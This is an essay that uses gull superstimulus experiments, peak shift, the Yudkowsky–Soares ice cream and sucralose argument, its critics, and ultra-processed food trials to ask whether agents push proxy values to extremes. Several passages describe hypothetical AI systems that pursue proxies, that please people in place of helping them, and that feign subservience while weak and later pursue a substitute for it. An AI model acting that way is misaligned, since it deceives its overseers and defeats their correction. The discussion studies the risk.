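# Human superstimuli as evidence about whether intelligent agents push proxy values to extremes

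## Superstimuli, proxies and the question they raise about AI

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The term comes from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his co-workers, who found in the mid-twentieth century that newly hatched gulls pecked faster at a painted rod than at a model of a parent's head. Other writers have since applied the idea to people, usually citing junk food, pornography and video games.

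People also cite superstimuli as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence. Human tastes evolved because they correlated with survival and reproduction, and people have since learned to make things that satisfy those tastes without serving either. If capable agents generally treat roughly right values this way, an AI system with such values is dangerous. The lesson is less clear if most people eat some candy and stop. The bird experiments are a good place to begin because researchers controlled the stimulus and counted the responses.

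### What the birds preferred

Gull chicks beg by pecking at a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the end of the lower half. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, though it looked very different from a gull's head.

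They did not test the difference statistically. *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did so for a close relative of the herring gull, on the island of Flat Holm. Ross-Smith hatched chicks in an incubator, so that they had never seen an adult, and counted how often they pecked in 30 seconds at a striped rod and at a flat card model of a gull's head. Across three experiments, the chicks pecked at the rod almost equally often, but their pecking at the head varied more.

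| What else the chicks saw | Chicks | Pecks at rod | Pecks at model head | Rod's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A head as seen from below | 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Heads with one feature of the rod added | 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 101% |
| Heads with three features of the rod added | 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 9% (not significant) |

So the rod's advantage ranged from very little to double. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in the last row pecked more at everything, including the plain head, because they were surrounded by highly attractive objects. Any single figure for how far a superstimulus beats the real thing therefore depends partly on the other objects in the test. The "real thing" here was also a card cut-out rather than a live, moving parent.

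Most of the effect came from the white rings, which no large gull has on its bill. Adding them to an otherwise ordinary model head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1. Changing the bill from yellow to red raised it from 10.4 to 13.9, a difference that could be chance, and making the bill longer or thinner did almost nothing. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the 10.5 extra pecks that the whole rod drew over the head.

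Greater exaggeration also stopped increasing the chicks' pecking fairly soon. When Ross-Smith tested rods of different thickness on chicks from wild nests, pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at 3 millimetres, held steady at 4.5 millimetres and fell to 15.7 at 12 millimetres. Most chicks preferred 3-millimetre rings to 6-millimetre ones, and a rod with rings along its whole length did no better overall than a rod with three. She describes supernormal preferences in animals generally as directional "but not necessarily open-ended". An open-ended preference, such as a miser's liking for money, is one that more resources can always satisfy a little better. The chicks' liking for stripes does not seem open-ended.

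The better-known finding about herring gulls is that chicks prefer a red spot to spots of other colours, but in Tinbergen's original data, published in a Dutch article in 1948, they pecked more at a black spot. He later blamed a flaw in his method, since he had shown the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures accordingly. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of his models to run the experiment both with red shown more often and with all the models shown equally often. Red came first only when the models were shown equally often, because the chicks lost interest in it when they saw it more than the rest. Tinbergen's corrected figures were therefore about right, although he had never run the test they described.

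Other gulls fit the pattern less well. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* (1962), Hailman reported that nine chicks pecked at a long, thin bill 20.7 times a minute and at a standard one 26.8 times. That agrees with Ross-Smith's finding that length and thinness add little by themselves.

The egg experiments are older, and popular accounts of them are less exact. In 1938 Tinbergen and the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back into its nest. According to Dewey (2007), Lorenz showed that a gigantic egg triggers the same movement. In popular versions, small songbirds leave their own pale eggs for huge, bright blue dummies with black dots, and keep sliding off them. Tinbergen's early work on herring gulls does not support a general preference for brighter eggs. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their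 Study*, reported that the shape of a dummy egg mattered but its colour hardly did. Blue, yellow, black and white eggs worked equally well, though red ones worked worse. A gull given a bright red egg would begin to sit, peck at the egg, and begin to sit again.

Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later studied the question by putting about two hundred dummy eggs, including square and giant ones, into nests on the island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, by Ghirlanda and Enquist, describes one set of choice tests in which herring gulls consistently took the lighter of two grey eggs but did not reliably prefer white, the lightest shade, to darker ones. Ross-Smith lists supernormal preferences for egg size or colour in four species, so the basic effect looks sound, though the comic details are more doubtful.

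### Why a response can peak outside its natural range

Innate responses depend on only a few of the features an animal can see, which Tinbergen called "sign stimuli". This partly explains why a gull chick can respond most to something that no gull has ever seen. A male stickleback attacks a crude model fish with a red underside far more than an accurate one without it. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is brown. Gull chicks will peck at cherries and at red rubber soles.

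Natural selection tunes such a response only over the range of stimuli that ancestors met. Chicks that pecked eagerly at small, red, high-contrast things in the nest got fed. Chicks never lost food by pecking at knitting needles, so selection never weakened their response to them. On this account, the preference is an accident that goes unnoticed until an experimenter tests for it.

There are rival accounts of why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill from below, as a crouching hatchling might first see it. Ross-Smith built a model of the bill from that angle, and chicks pecked at it no more than at the head in profile. She found somewhat more support for the idea that the rod looks like food. Worms and small fish are thin, often reddish and sometimes ringed, and her chicks did choose food items with these features, though she could not rule out accident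 as the explanation. If the rod works because it looks like a worm, the chick is responding to two useful cues at once, and the case is a poor example of a single cue carried too far.

Learned behaviour has the same quirk, and there the mechanism is clearer. Suppose an animal gets a reward for responding to one stimulus but not to a similar one, and learns to tell them apart. When it is then tested on a range of new stimuli, it often responds most strongly to one beyond the rewarded stimulus, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift.

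Ghirlanda and Enquist explain it with a little algebra. Describe a stimulus s by the activity that it causes in each of N receptor cells, as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The overlap of two stimuli a and b is the sum of the products, cell by cell:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

Write s⁺ for the rewarded stimulus and s⁻ for the unrewarded one. The model ranks any new stimulus by how much more it overlaps with the former than with the latter:

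d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

Now take the stimuli that lie on a straight line through the two, s(x) = x s⁺ + (1 − x) s⁻. At x = 0 this is the unrewarded stimulus, at x = 1 the rewarded one, and at x = 2 something as far again on the other side. Substituting gives

d(s(x)) = ‖s⁺ − s⁻‖² x + a constant

The number in front of x is a squared distance, so it is positive whenever the two stimuli differ, and the predicted response keeps rising past the rewarded stimulus until the receptors reach their limit. Training taught the animal a direction but gave it no information about where to stop. For example, with two receptors and invented numbers, let s⁻ be (0.2, 0.5) and s⁺ be (0.5, 0.5). Then d is 0.06 for the unrewarded stimulus, 0.15 for the rewarded one and 0.24 for (0.8, 0.5), which the animal has never met.

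Rats behave roughly as the formula predicts. Huff, Sherman and Cohn trained two groups of rats with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding one group only for responding to the louder noise and the other only for responding to the quieter one. Both groups responded more as the loudness moved from the unrewarded level towards the rewarded one.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) later reviewed evidence from insects, fish, birds and mammals, and found no difference in principle between peak shift and the supernormal responses of untrained animals. It also found that responses often keep climbing as a stimulus gets more intense, but that when a change only rearranges a constant amount of stimulation on the sense organs, the response peaks close to the familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to that stimulus. Even in simple animals, then, whether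 an exaggerated stimulus beats the familiar one by a wide margin depends on what is being exaggerated.

### Proxies and the pressure on them

A *proxy* is something an agent pursues or gets rewarded for that usually goes along with a further goal. A traveller who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using the queue as a proxy for good food. The *original function* of a proxy is the effect that led evolution or a training process to favour it. The original function of a child's sweet tooth, for instance, was to steer children towards ripe fruit and its calories.

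*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a person or system searches for and selects options that score high on some measure. A tenant who views five flats and takes the cheapest applies a little of it. Software that sorts every flat in the country by price applies far more, and the flat at the top of its list may well be derelict or listed at the wrong price. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people select hard for it. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will soon have staff who hang up on difficult customers.

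Not every agent applies much pressure. *Satisficing* means taking an option that is good enough instead of continuing to search for the best, as a driver does by taking the first free parking space within a short walk of the shop. The American economist Herbert Simon developed the idea in a 1956 paper about an imaginary organism that wanders over a surface with scattered food, sees only a short way ahead and must eat before its reserves run out. Simon showed that very simple rules give the organism a good chance of survival, and that it doesn't need a scale for ranking every possible action.

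*Value fragility* is the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to outcomes of almost no value. Similarly, dialling a ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit does not reach someone who closely resembles the intended person. An agent with the same slightly wrong values may do little harm if it settles for good enough, so it is useful to know whether people settle or push their values to extremes.

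### From gulls to candy bars

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard, did much to extend the animal findings to people. Her book *Waistland* (2007) treats junk food as an exaggeration of the sugar, salt and fat that people evolved to crave, and television as an exaggeration of social cues such as laughter and smiling faces. *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) applies the same account to sex, nurturing, the defence of territory and entertainment. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it is for animals. Researchers can't raise people in isolation and then test their first response to junk food, and what an adult eats also reflects habit, price and advertising.

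Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described the idea in machine-learning terms in the same year as *Waistland*. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, Yudkowsky (2007) wrote that a candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything in our ancestors' environment, and called it "a point in tastespace that wasn't in the training dataset". The essay opens with the deaths of at least three people after they played online games for days without rest. Yudkowsky asks how a product can become so involving that after 57 hours a customer would rather play for another hour than eat or sleep.

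Yudkowsky's answer is mainly about markets. Game makers compete, and one who makes a game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers (the figures are illustrative), so they have an incentive to keep strengthening the stimulus even after it starts to hurt the buyer. He argues that people can resist, but that resistance draws on a limited supply of mental energy that evolved to cope with weaker temptations. A replication across 23 laboratories, published by Martin Hagger and colleagues in 2016, found that the effect of willpower depletion was close to zero, which weakens his claim about resistance but not his argument about competition.

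The deaths are weaker evidence than their prominence in the essay suggests. Yudkowsky called playing until death "still the exception rather than the rule" and considered that game makers might have no reason to push players past the point where they lose their jobs and cannot pay the subscription. Three deaths among many millions of players show that the extreme exists, but almost nothing about how common it is. Readers who commented on the essay also discussed whether people can avoid temptation. One observed that people who find candy too tempting can choose to work where there is no candy machine, and that in economists' models such self-control tends to be good enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. Another had never bought *World of Warcraft* because he expected to become addicted to it. A third pointed out that supermarkets put candy beside the checkout, where nobody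 can avoid it.

The essay mentions training data, but its subject is people. The extension to AI is by analogy, with training in place of evolution, the values a system picks up in training in place of taste buds, and the new options open to a capable system in place of the candy factory. Yudkowsky has since preferred ice cream as the example.

### The dispute

One side holds that intelligence and technology widen the gap between a proxy and its original function. A forager could find little sweeter than honey, so a sweet tooth did little harm. With chemistry and factories, humans can make almost anything their tastes favour, and a more capable agent would have even more options to search.

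Critics of the fragility claim reply that people who have the means to go to extremes mostly do not. Rich people can afford unlimited candy and video games, but they typically still eat dinner and go to bed. Humans want many different things, many of these wants can be satisfied, and they compete with one another, so roughly right values may be safer than the fragility claim implies.

These positions are easier to compare if we separate three questions. The first is how far average behaviour moves when a superstimulus becomes available. For Ross-Smith's chicks, the change ranged from 9% to a doubling, depending on the setting, and there is no reason to expect a single figure for people either.

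An average can hide how many individuals go to an extreme. Among Hailman's nine laughing gulls, one pecked 46 times at the long, thin bill and 37 times at the standard one, while another pecked 8 times at the long, thin bill and 42 times at the standard one. A product that shifts everyone's habits slightly can produce the same average as one that has no effect on most people but seriously harms a few.

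Tinbergen's team searched through models such as the striped rod, and the gull chicks pecked at what they were given. Candy is partly like this, since a company searches for the recipe that sells and the customer picks from a shelf. The worry about AI concerns an agent that itself searches hard for whatever its values rate highest, so a weakness for superstimuli that somebody else designed is only indirect evidence about such an agent. But the roles of designer and consumer overlap in humans. The people who design candy bars have the same taste buds as the people who eat them, and anyone who makes fudge at home is both.

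## Ice cream and sucralose: could evolved tastes have been predicted?

In 2007 Yudkowsky used the candy bar to show how manufacturers can exploit an evolved taste. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use ice cream to argue that nobody can work out what a mind will want just from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. They conclude that a very capable AI system would pursue things its makers never intended, and that human extinction would be a side effect.

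In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument with animals, which had to eat long before any of them understood food. They use squirrels as an example. To store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed in spring, a squirrel would need to understand winter, food and mating, and how they connect. Squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter without that understanding, and those with an urge to hide nuts survived more often. The urge is crude, and in the few studies the supplement mentions, squirrels lost more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where they had put them.

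On this account, human appetite began the same way. For people to take pleasure in nutrition itself, natural selection would have had to produce genes for a concept of health, for knowing which tastes and smells go with healthy food, and for linking that knowledge to the desire to eat. Connecting sweetness to an existing reward system was far easier, and it worked until people learned to manufacture food. Someone who ate only the tastiest products would now find it harder to attract a mate and have children.

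According to a footnote in the supplement, knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings. This concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because a woman who turns down a second slice of cake because of what she knows about sugar is acting for her health, which is closer to the original function of appetite than her taste for sweetness is.

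Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training resembles evolution in this respect. Gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers little by little to improve its score, tends to keep whatever improves the score soonest. If a chatbot earns approval both by helping people and by pleasing them, its training examples do not determine which of the two it ends up pursuing.

The book uses a thought experiment about aliens studying early humans to show how little an observer could learn from the training alone. The aliens know that human taste buds respond to fat and sugar because both carry energy, and perhaps that people need salt. They would predict that humans would want raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but they would not foresee ice cream or sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy.

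### How bear fat came into it

Yudkowsky used to make a simpler claim, saying on the *Bankless* podcast in 2023 that the ancestral environment contained nothing with as much sugar, salt and fat combined as ice cream. A reader pointed out that honey poured over animal fat is a counterexample. Ice cream is roughly 20% sugar and 10% fat, while an equal mixture of honey and animal fat is 41% sugar and 50% fat. At three parts honey to seven parts fat, the mixture is also saltier than ice cream, even without added salt.

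Yudkowsky answered "Point conceded". He thought the analogy survived but had become harder to explain to a general audience. People ended up preferring a food that didn't exist when their tastes evolved. Their preference also depends on details that have no obvious counterpart in their ancestors' lives, such as whether the ice cream is cold or melted.

The same reader cited an experiment in which people liked ice cream best at around 15% sugar and 15% fat. This peak was far below the strongest mixture available, much as the gull chicks' pecking peaked at a rod 3 millimetres thick. The aliens predict wrongly partly because they assume that people want as much sugar and fat as they can get. On this reading, ice cream, the best-known example of an unpredictable taste, also shows that a taste can have a limit.

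Another reader speculated that cold may let people take in more sugar than they would otherwise accept, since melted ice cream and lukewarm cola both taste too sweet. If so, ice cream overcomes a natural limit on appetite and fits Yudkowsky's argument better than his original version of the example did.

### Six people and a jar of bear fat

In November 2025 a blogger served bear fat with honey and salt flakes at Inkhaven, a residency for bloggers. The fat was rendered rather than raw, to avoid parasites, and came with bread and crackers. Signore Galilei's *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) reports that about ten people attended and six rated the snack and ice cream out of 10 in a survey. The blogger, who posts on the forum LessWrong as aggliu, later published the individual scores. Both foods averaged 8.5. Three people preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat and one gave both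 a 10.

Six scores are too few to show which food people prefer. One taster put the snack three points ahead, and two others put ice cream two points ahead. With that much disagreement, even a random sample of six could easily miss a true difference of two points in either direction, and these tasters were not a random sample, since they had chosen to try bear fat and fill in a form. Aggliu also cautioned that the snack was a novelty, that the tasters were comparing it with a memory of ice cream, and that the snack had good local honey while the ice cream they remembered may have been an ordinary supermarket one. The tasting does show that the mixture isn't disgusting and that some people like it very much.

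Yudkowsky first commented on the post that the snack is not popular in supermarkets. He guessed that some of his followers praised it because they were so set on proving him wrong, or that they hadn't much liked ice cream to begin with. Aggliu was asked in a follow-up comment why nobody was betting on the snack as a product if a third of those who tried it preferred it to ice cream. Aggliu replied that bears are wild animals and that even a food truck would struggle to get a steady supply of autumn bear fat.

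The book's point is more about which foods sell than which foods people enjoy. One of the blog's readers observed that the aliens would not be silly to think people might like bear fat with honey, but would be wrong to expect it to become a major human treat. Signore Galilei largely accepts this, since ice cream is what people mass-produce. But sales also depend on what a food costs to make, and aliens could have worked out a lot about those costs.

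### What better-informed aliens might have guessed

Several commenters thought basic biology was enough to rule out bear fat. Bears are dangerous, breed slowly and are hard to fence in. They also eat some meat, which makes them inefficient to raise for food, because about nine-tenths of the energy is lost at each step from plants to plant-eaters to meat-eaters. Milking an animal also yields calories more efficiently than killing it.

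Digestion is another reason to prefer cream. One commenter argued that a meal of pure fat makes people feel sick, whereas cream is much easier to digest in quantity because its fat is already dispersed in water. Another commenter had often drunk 150 millilitres of olive oil and found it fine if he sipped it over 45 minutes. People have good reason to be disgusted by raw bear, because it can carry parasites, but that disgust can change with experience. Germans happily eat raw pork on bread because they trust the meat supply to be safe.

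These facts make sweetened cream from a domesticated plant-eater a reasonable guess. Freezing it is harder to guess, as the commenter who had argued most fully for predictability admitted. The reasons are also easy to find for anyone who already knows the answer. Another participant asked him whether he could make such a prediction about something he didn't already know. He replied that nobody needs to predict ice cream a million years in advance. Thousands of years passed between the first livestock and widespread ice cream, and people could learn about cream and fat during that time.

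Cost doesn't explain everything, because lard and beef tallow are easy to mass-produce and neither has become a popular treat with honey and salt. Maple-glazed bacon is more or less such a treat, since it is fatty, sweet and salty, and shops sell plenty of it. So the aliens would have been roughly right about the kind of food people like, though they would have missed its most successful example.

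One commenter pointed out that if people prefer bear fat and eat ice cream only because it is cheaper, they would move towards what the aliens predicted as they grew richer and more capable. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that a mind's choices become less predictable as its power grows. The commenter still thought the wider argument held, because people who could design any food they liked, or alter their own taste buds, would choose something stranger than bear fat or ice cream. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about future people based on the theory, so it can't also count as evidence for the theory.

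### Ordinary learning or a failure to generalize?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, accepts most of this history but denies that it illustrates a problem with AI training. Evolution gave people circuits that produce a reward when they eat sugar, fat or salt. When someone tries ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Companies profit from selling foods that trigger the circuits strongly. Pope sees this as only ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeats whatever brought a reward.

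In machine learning, misgeneralization usually means that a system learns in one setting and then behaves wrongly in another. A modern child's taste for ice cream doesn't fit this description, because the child learned what to eat in a world that already had ice cream, and evolution could not stop it from being rewarding. AI developers can choose both the data and the rewards, so Pope advises them not to reward a system for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use reward functions that are themselves produced by training, and they don't know exactly what those functions reward.

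His critics replied that this is the failure at issue. One asked whether he was proposing to use the true reward function. Among the foods available to early humans, a rule that rewarded sugar and fat gave much the same results as a rule that rewarded nourishing food, but the two rules give different results for ice cream. A designer who can teach only by example may not notice which wrong rules the examples still allow. Another critic pointed out that AI systems will eventually leave their curated training data and have new experiences in the world. Their developers will then have chosen the reward mechanism but not each reward, as happened with evolution.

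Pope answered that he was not offering a solution, only denying that ice cream is an example of the failure people use it to illustrate. He seems right about the mechanism, which makes the taste for ice cream easier to predict than the book suggests. Aliens who could find the reward circuits, or give a volunteer some ice cream to taste, would soon discover it. The critic who argued with Pope at greatest length agreed that an agent doing what it gets rewarded for has not misunderstood its training. But the critic still considered the badly chosen reward a failure, and expected developers to make the same mistake by choosing simple rewards over correct ones.

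The practical disagreement is about supervision. Ice cream did not exist when human tastes evolved, and evolution cannot correct a living person's tastes, whereas a company can watch what its system does, stop it and retrain it. One participant suggested that deployed systems should not learn from live experience. Their developers would instead log surprising events, use the logs to improve a simulator, and train the next version there with rewards they control. This would prevent systems from acquiring tastes the way people came to like ice cream, provided the developers recognised bad rewards when they saw them.

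### Hanson's objection

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would apply to human descendants, who will also change through selection and training. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, the same reasoning implies that our descendants will lose everything of value and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it may change faster or because its desires are easier to reshape. He answers that culture already changes human values quickly and makes people quite pliable.

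A commenter replied by comparing values to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to the blueprint will ruin a good one, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the design without breaking it. Good values could likewise pass down through descendants if people who hold them take care to create others who do. This answers the charge that the argument condemns all change, but it assumes that AI developers are more like someone making random changes than like the engineer, which is much of what Hanson disputes.

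Hanson also doubts that an agent's later wants are wholly unpredictable from its past selection or training, and that they can only be influenced early. The food example gives some support to both doubts. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", yet the aliens in their own example correctly identify fat, sugar and salt. People also kept adjusting their diets long after their tastes evolved, partly by switching to sugar-free sweeteners.

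### Sucralose and the limits of a taste

Sucralose looks like a stronger example than ice cream because it separates sweetness from energy completely. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI might act subservient while it is weak and later invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", something that would satisfy whatever drive had made it obey but involve no obedience.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* questions the sucralose example. It argues that evolution favored a taste for energy-rich food because energy helped people survive and reproduce. In a rich country with plenty of food, a sweet tooth leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. Sucralose then defeats the goal of getting people to eat energy-rich food, but moves them back towards the original function of helping them survive and reproduce.

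It is less certain how well the patch works. In a study of 75 young adults, described in FoundMyFitness' *Artificial sweetener sucralose may disrupt the brain's appetite regulation*, drinking sucralose increased hunger. *Short-Term Consumption of Sucralose with, but Not without, Carbohydrate* (Dalenberg et al., 2020) found that people who consumed sucralose with a carbohydrate became less sensitive to insulin, while those who consumed it alone did not. Both experiments were short, and neither settles what a diet-drink habit does over years. Given these results, it is reasonable to hope that sucralose moves people back towards health, but this is not established.

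The reviewer's other objection is about quantity. Nobody starves or fails to have children because they are too busy eating Splenda, a brand of sucralose. Even mice show some restraint. In a nine-week experiment reported by *Olive Oil Times*, mice on sucralose-sweetened chow weighed no more than mice on plain chow, although they kept choosing chow with added sucralose or mineral oil when they had the option. They had a lasting preference for the taste but did not overeat to get more of it. (Feeding trials have since measured how far engineered food raises what people eat.)

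The taste example combines two claims, that learned tastes are hard to predict and that agents pursue them without limit. Either can be true without the other. A man may develop a passion for pickled walnuts at fifty that nobody foresaw, and be satisfied with one jar a month. A miser's love of money is easy to foresee but open-ended. Ice cream moderately supports the claim about prediction, since even well-informed aliens would probably have missed the details, but it is almost no evidence that agents pursue learned tastes without limit.

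The second claim matters more to anyone living alongside a powerful AI system. A system with a bizarre taste that a single power station could satisfy might leave nearly everything else alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue separately that it would not stop there, because one open-ended preference among many is enough to keep it going. The semi-outsider review replies that competing desires usually stop people before they fully satisfy any one of them. For example, a person who loves ice cream also wants to fit into their clothes.

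## Ultra-processed food: how far engineered food raises what people eat

Researchers can test how well other desires hold a taste back most easily with food, because they can serve people a meal and weigh the leftovers. Most of these experiments compare *ultra-processed* food with less processed food. The term comes from NOVA, a Brazilian system that sorts foods into four groups by the type and amount of processing. The ultra-processed group, which includes fizzy drinks, crisps, sweets and ready meals, consists of industrial mixtures of extracted ingredients and additives.

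Ultra-processed food is only a rough match for superstimuli. The category includes some wholegrain bread, which few people find irresistible, and excludes home-made chocolate cake. *Public health policy should be grounded in established evidence that acknowledges uncertainty* points out that home-made cake can contain as many calories per gram as factory-made cake. Which foods count as highly processed also depends on the classification system. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) describes a Spanish study of 7,447 people that compared NOVA with three other systems. When people were ranked into fifths by how much highly processed food they ate, NOVA and each of the other systems placed fewer than a third of them in the same fifth.

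### How a company finds the best recipe

Howard Moskowitz, an American food scientist and market researcher, worked on Prego spaghetti sauce and Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper. In Retro Report's *Bliss Point*, he describes giving people about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asking how sweet each tasted and how much they liked it. Liking rose with the amount of sugar up to a peak, called the "bliss point", and then fell.

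Product developers asked him to try the same thing with several ingredients at once. One standard method is to fit a curved surface to the tasters' scores. If x is the percentage of sugar and y the percentage of fat, predicted liking is

L = a + bx + cy − dx² − ey² + fxy

The term fxy makes the best amount of one ingredient depend on the amount of the other. For a given fat level y, liking peaks when the sugar level is (b + fy) / (2d). With invented values of b = 4, d = 0.2 and f = 0.08, the best sugar level is 10% in a fat-free product and 12% in one with 10% fat. A company that varied only the sugar would not find this difference.

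Ipsos' *Moving Past the Tweak to Uncover the Optimal* (2015) describes designed experiments of this kind, which vary two or three ingredients together. It also describes a cheaper method, the "just about right" scale, on which tasters mark a drink as too sweet, not sweet enough or about right. The cheaper method is flawed because people can be wrong about what they want, as when they sincerely believe they want "dark, rich, hearty" coffee. In the coffee experiment reported in *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015), tasters preferred a recipe based on how much they liked the samples to one based on their stated ideal. A company therefore does better to measure how much customers like samples than to ask them what they want.

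The measurements can be very detailed. An article by the journalist Michael Moss, reposted by Grandmother Africa, describes a 135-page report that Moskowitz wrote for a soda maker. The report covers how different groups responded to strong and weak vanilla, aroma and "mouth feel". The researchers also asked tasters how likely they were to buy the drink. Moskowitz found that people fall into groups with different bliss points, and Prego's range grew from three or four sauces to 37.

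Companies apply a lot of optimization pressure, but they are searching for the recipe people like most, which, as with ice cream, is rarely the sweetest one possible. Moskowitz says the bliss point makes food delicious and denies that it makes anyone addicted, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Feeding trials give a more independent measure of how much extra people eat.

### Two weeks on a hospital ward

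*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the first randomized trial of this question. Twenty adults lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days, eating an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. At each meal they had up to an hour to eat as much or as little as they liked. The researchers matched the food offered in the two diets for calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fibre, and roughly for protein.

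Participants ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. Among the 19 with complete measurements of energy use, intake averaged 2,963 kcal a day on the ultra-processed diet, 19% more than the 2,491 kcal on the unprocessed diet. Participants gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. All the extra energy came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake hardly changed.

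The effect nearly disappeared on the one day a week that each participant spent in a sealed chamber that measured energy use. Intake on those days was 2,651 and 2,627 kcal on the two diets. The chamber meals were not served on the ward on other days, and perhaps they differed less from each other. Or perhaps people eat differently when shut in a small room. In either case, we can't predict how much people will eat from the label "ultra-processed" alone.

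The extra eating also shrank with time, although in the final week of each diet people still ate 459 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed one. Each day, intake fell by about 25 kcal on the ultra-processed diet and by about 8 kcal on the unprocessed diet, though the smaller decline could be chance. Rutigliani and colleagues extend the ultra-processed trend and conclude that the gap between the diets would have nearly closed within another two weeks. If both trends continued, it would take about three more weeks to close, but two weeks of data can't show whether they would continue.

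### Longer trials and smaller effects

The UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025), lasted longer and took place in people's homes. The researchers recruited 55 overweight or obese hospital staff in England, 90% of them women. Each was due to spend eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, with a four-week break in between. The researchers delivered around 4,000 kcal of free food a day and told people to eat as much as they wanted. Both diets followed the British government's guide to healthy eating.

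People lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, which the researchers had expected to cause weight gain. Before the trial, participants got 67% of their calories from ultra-processed food. On the ultra-processed diet this rose to about 91%, but they also ate more fibre, fruit and vegetables than they were used to. People can therefore lose a modest amount of weight while eating mostly ultra-processed food, at least for eight weeks and when the food is fairly nutritious.

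Changes in body composition suggest that, relative to what they burned, people took in about 170 kcal a day less on the minimally processed diet, or 8% of the 2,122 kcal they had reported eating before the trial. Their food diaries gave a larger gap of 327 kcal, but people often misreport what they eat.

Even the smaller figure may partly reflect participants' dislike of the minimally processed food. They rated it lower for flavour, delivery and preparation. Ten participants dropped out while on that diet, and none did while on the ultra-processed one. However, cravings for savoury food fell by 13 points on the minimally processed diet and by only 3 on the ultra-processed one, so those who stayed do not seem to have spent the eight weeks craving savoury snacks.

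*Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) reviews these two trials along with one from Japan and one from Copenhagen. The Japanese trial had the largest effect, but it included only nine men, who spent a week on each diet, and the ultra-processed diet had about 15 grams less fibre a day. The Copenhagen researchers assigned men to adequate or excess calories, so their trial provides little evidence about how much people eat when left to themselves.

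| Trial | People | Time on each diet | Extra intake on ultra-processed diet | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ward, 2019 | 20 | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day | +0.9 kg ultra-processed, −0.9 kg unprocessed |
| Japan, 2024 | 9 | 1 week | 813 kcal a day | Gain on both, 1.1 kg more on ultra-processed |
| Copenhagen, 2025 | 43 | 3 weeks | No significant difference | Loss on unprocessed only |
| UPDATE, 2025 | 55 | 8 weeks | About 170 kcal a day (estimated) | −0.9 kg ultra-processed, −1.8 kg minimally processed |

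Some of the gap may come from people eating less of a diet they are not used to. *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?* (Ball, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Danish, Dutch and British researchers who suspect this, since most participants normally eat a lot of ultra-processed food. This is a reasonable worry about the UPDATE trial, but it fits the American ward study less well because participants there rated the two diets as about equally familiar.

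### Density, speed or taste

Hall and colleagues matched the two diets for calories per gram, but only by counting drinks. The ultra-processed meals were short of fibre, so they dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks, and the weight of the drinks lowered the average calories per gram. Without drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 kcal per gram and the unprocessed ones 1.06.

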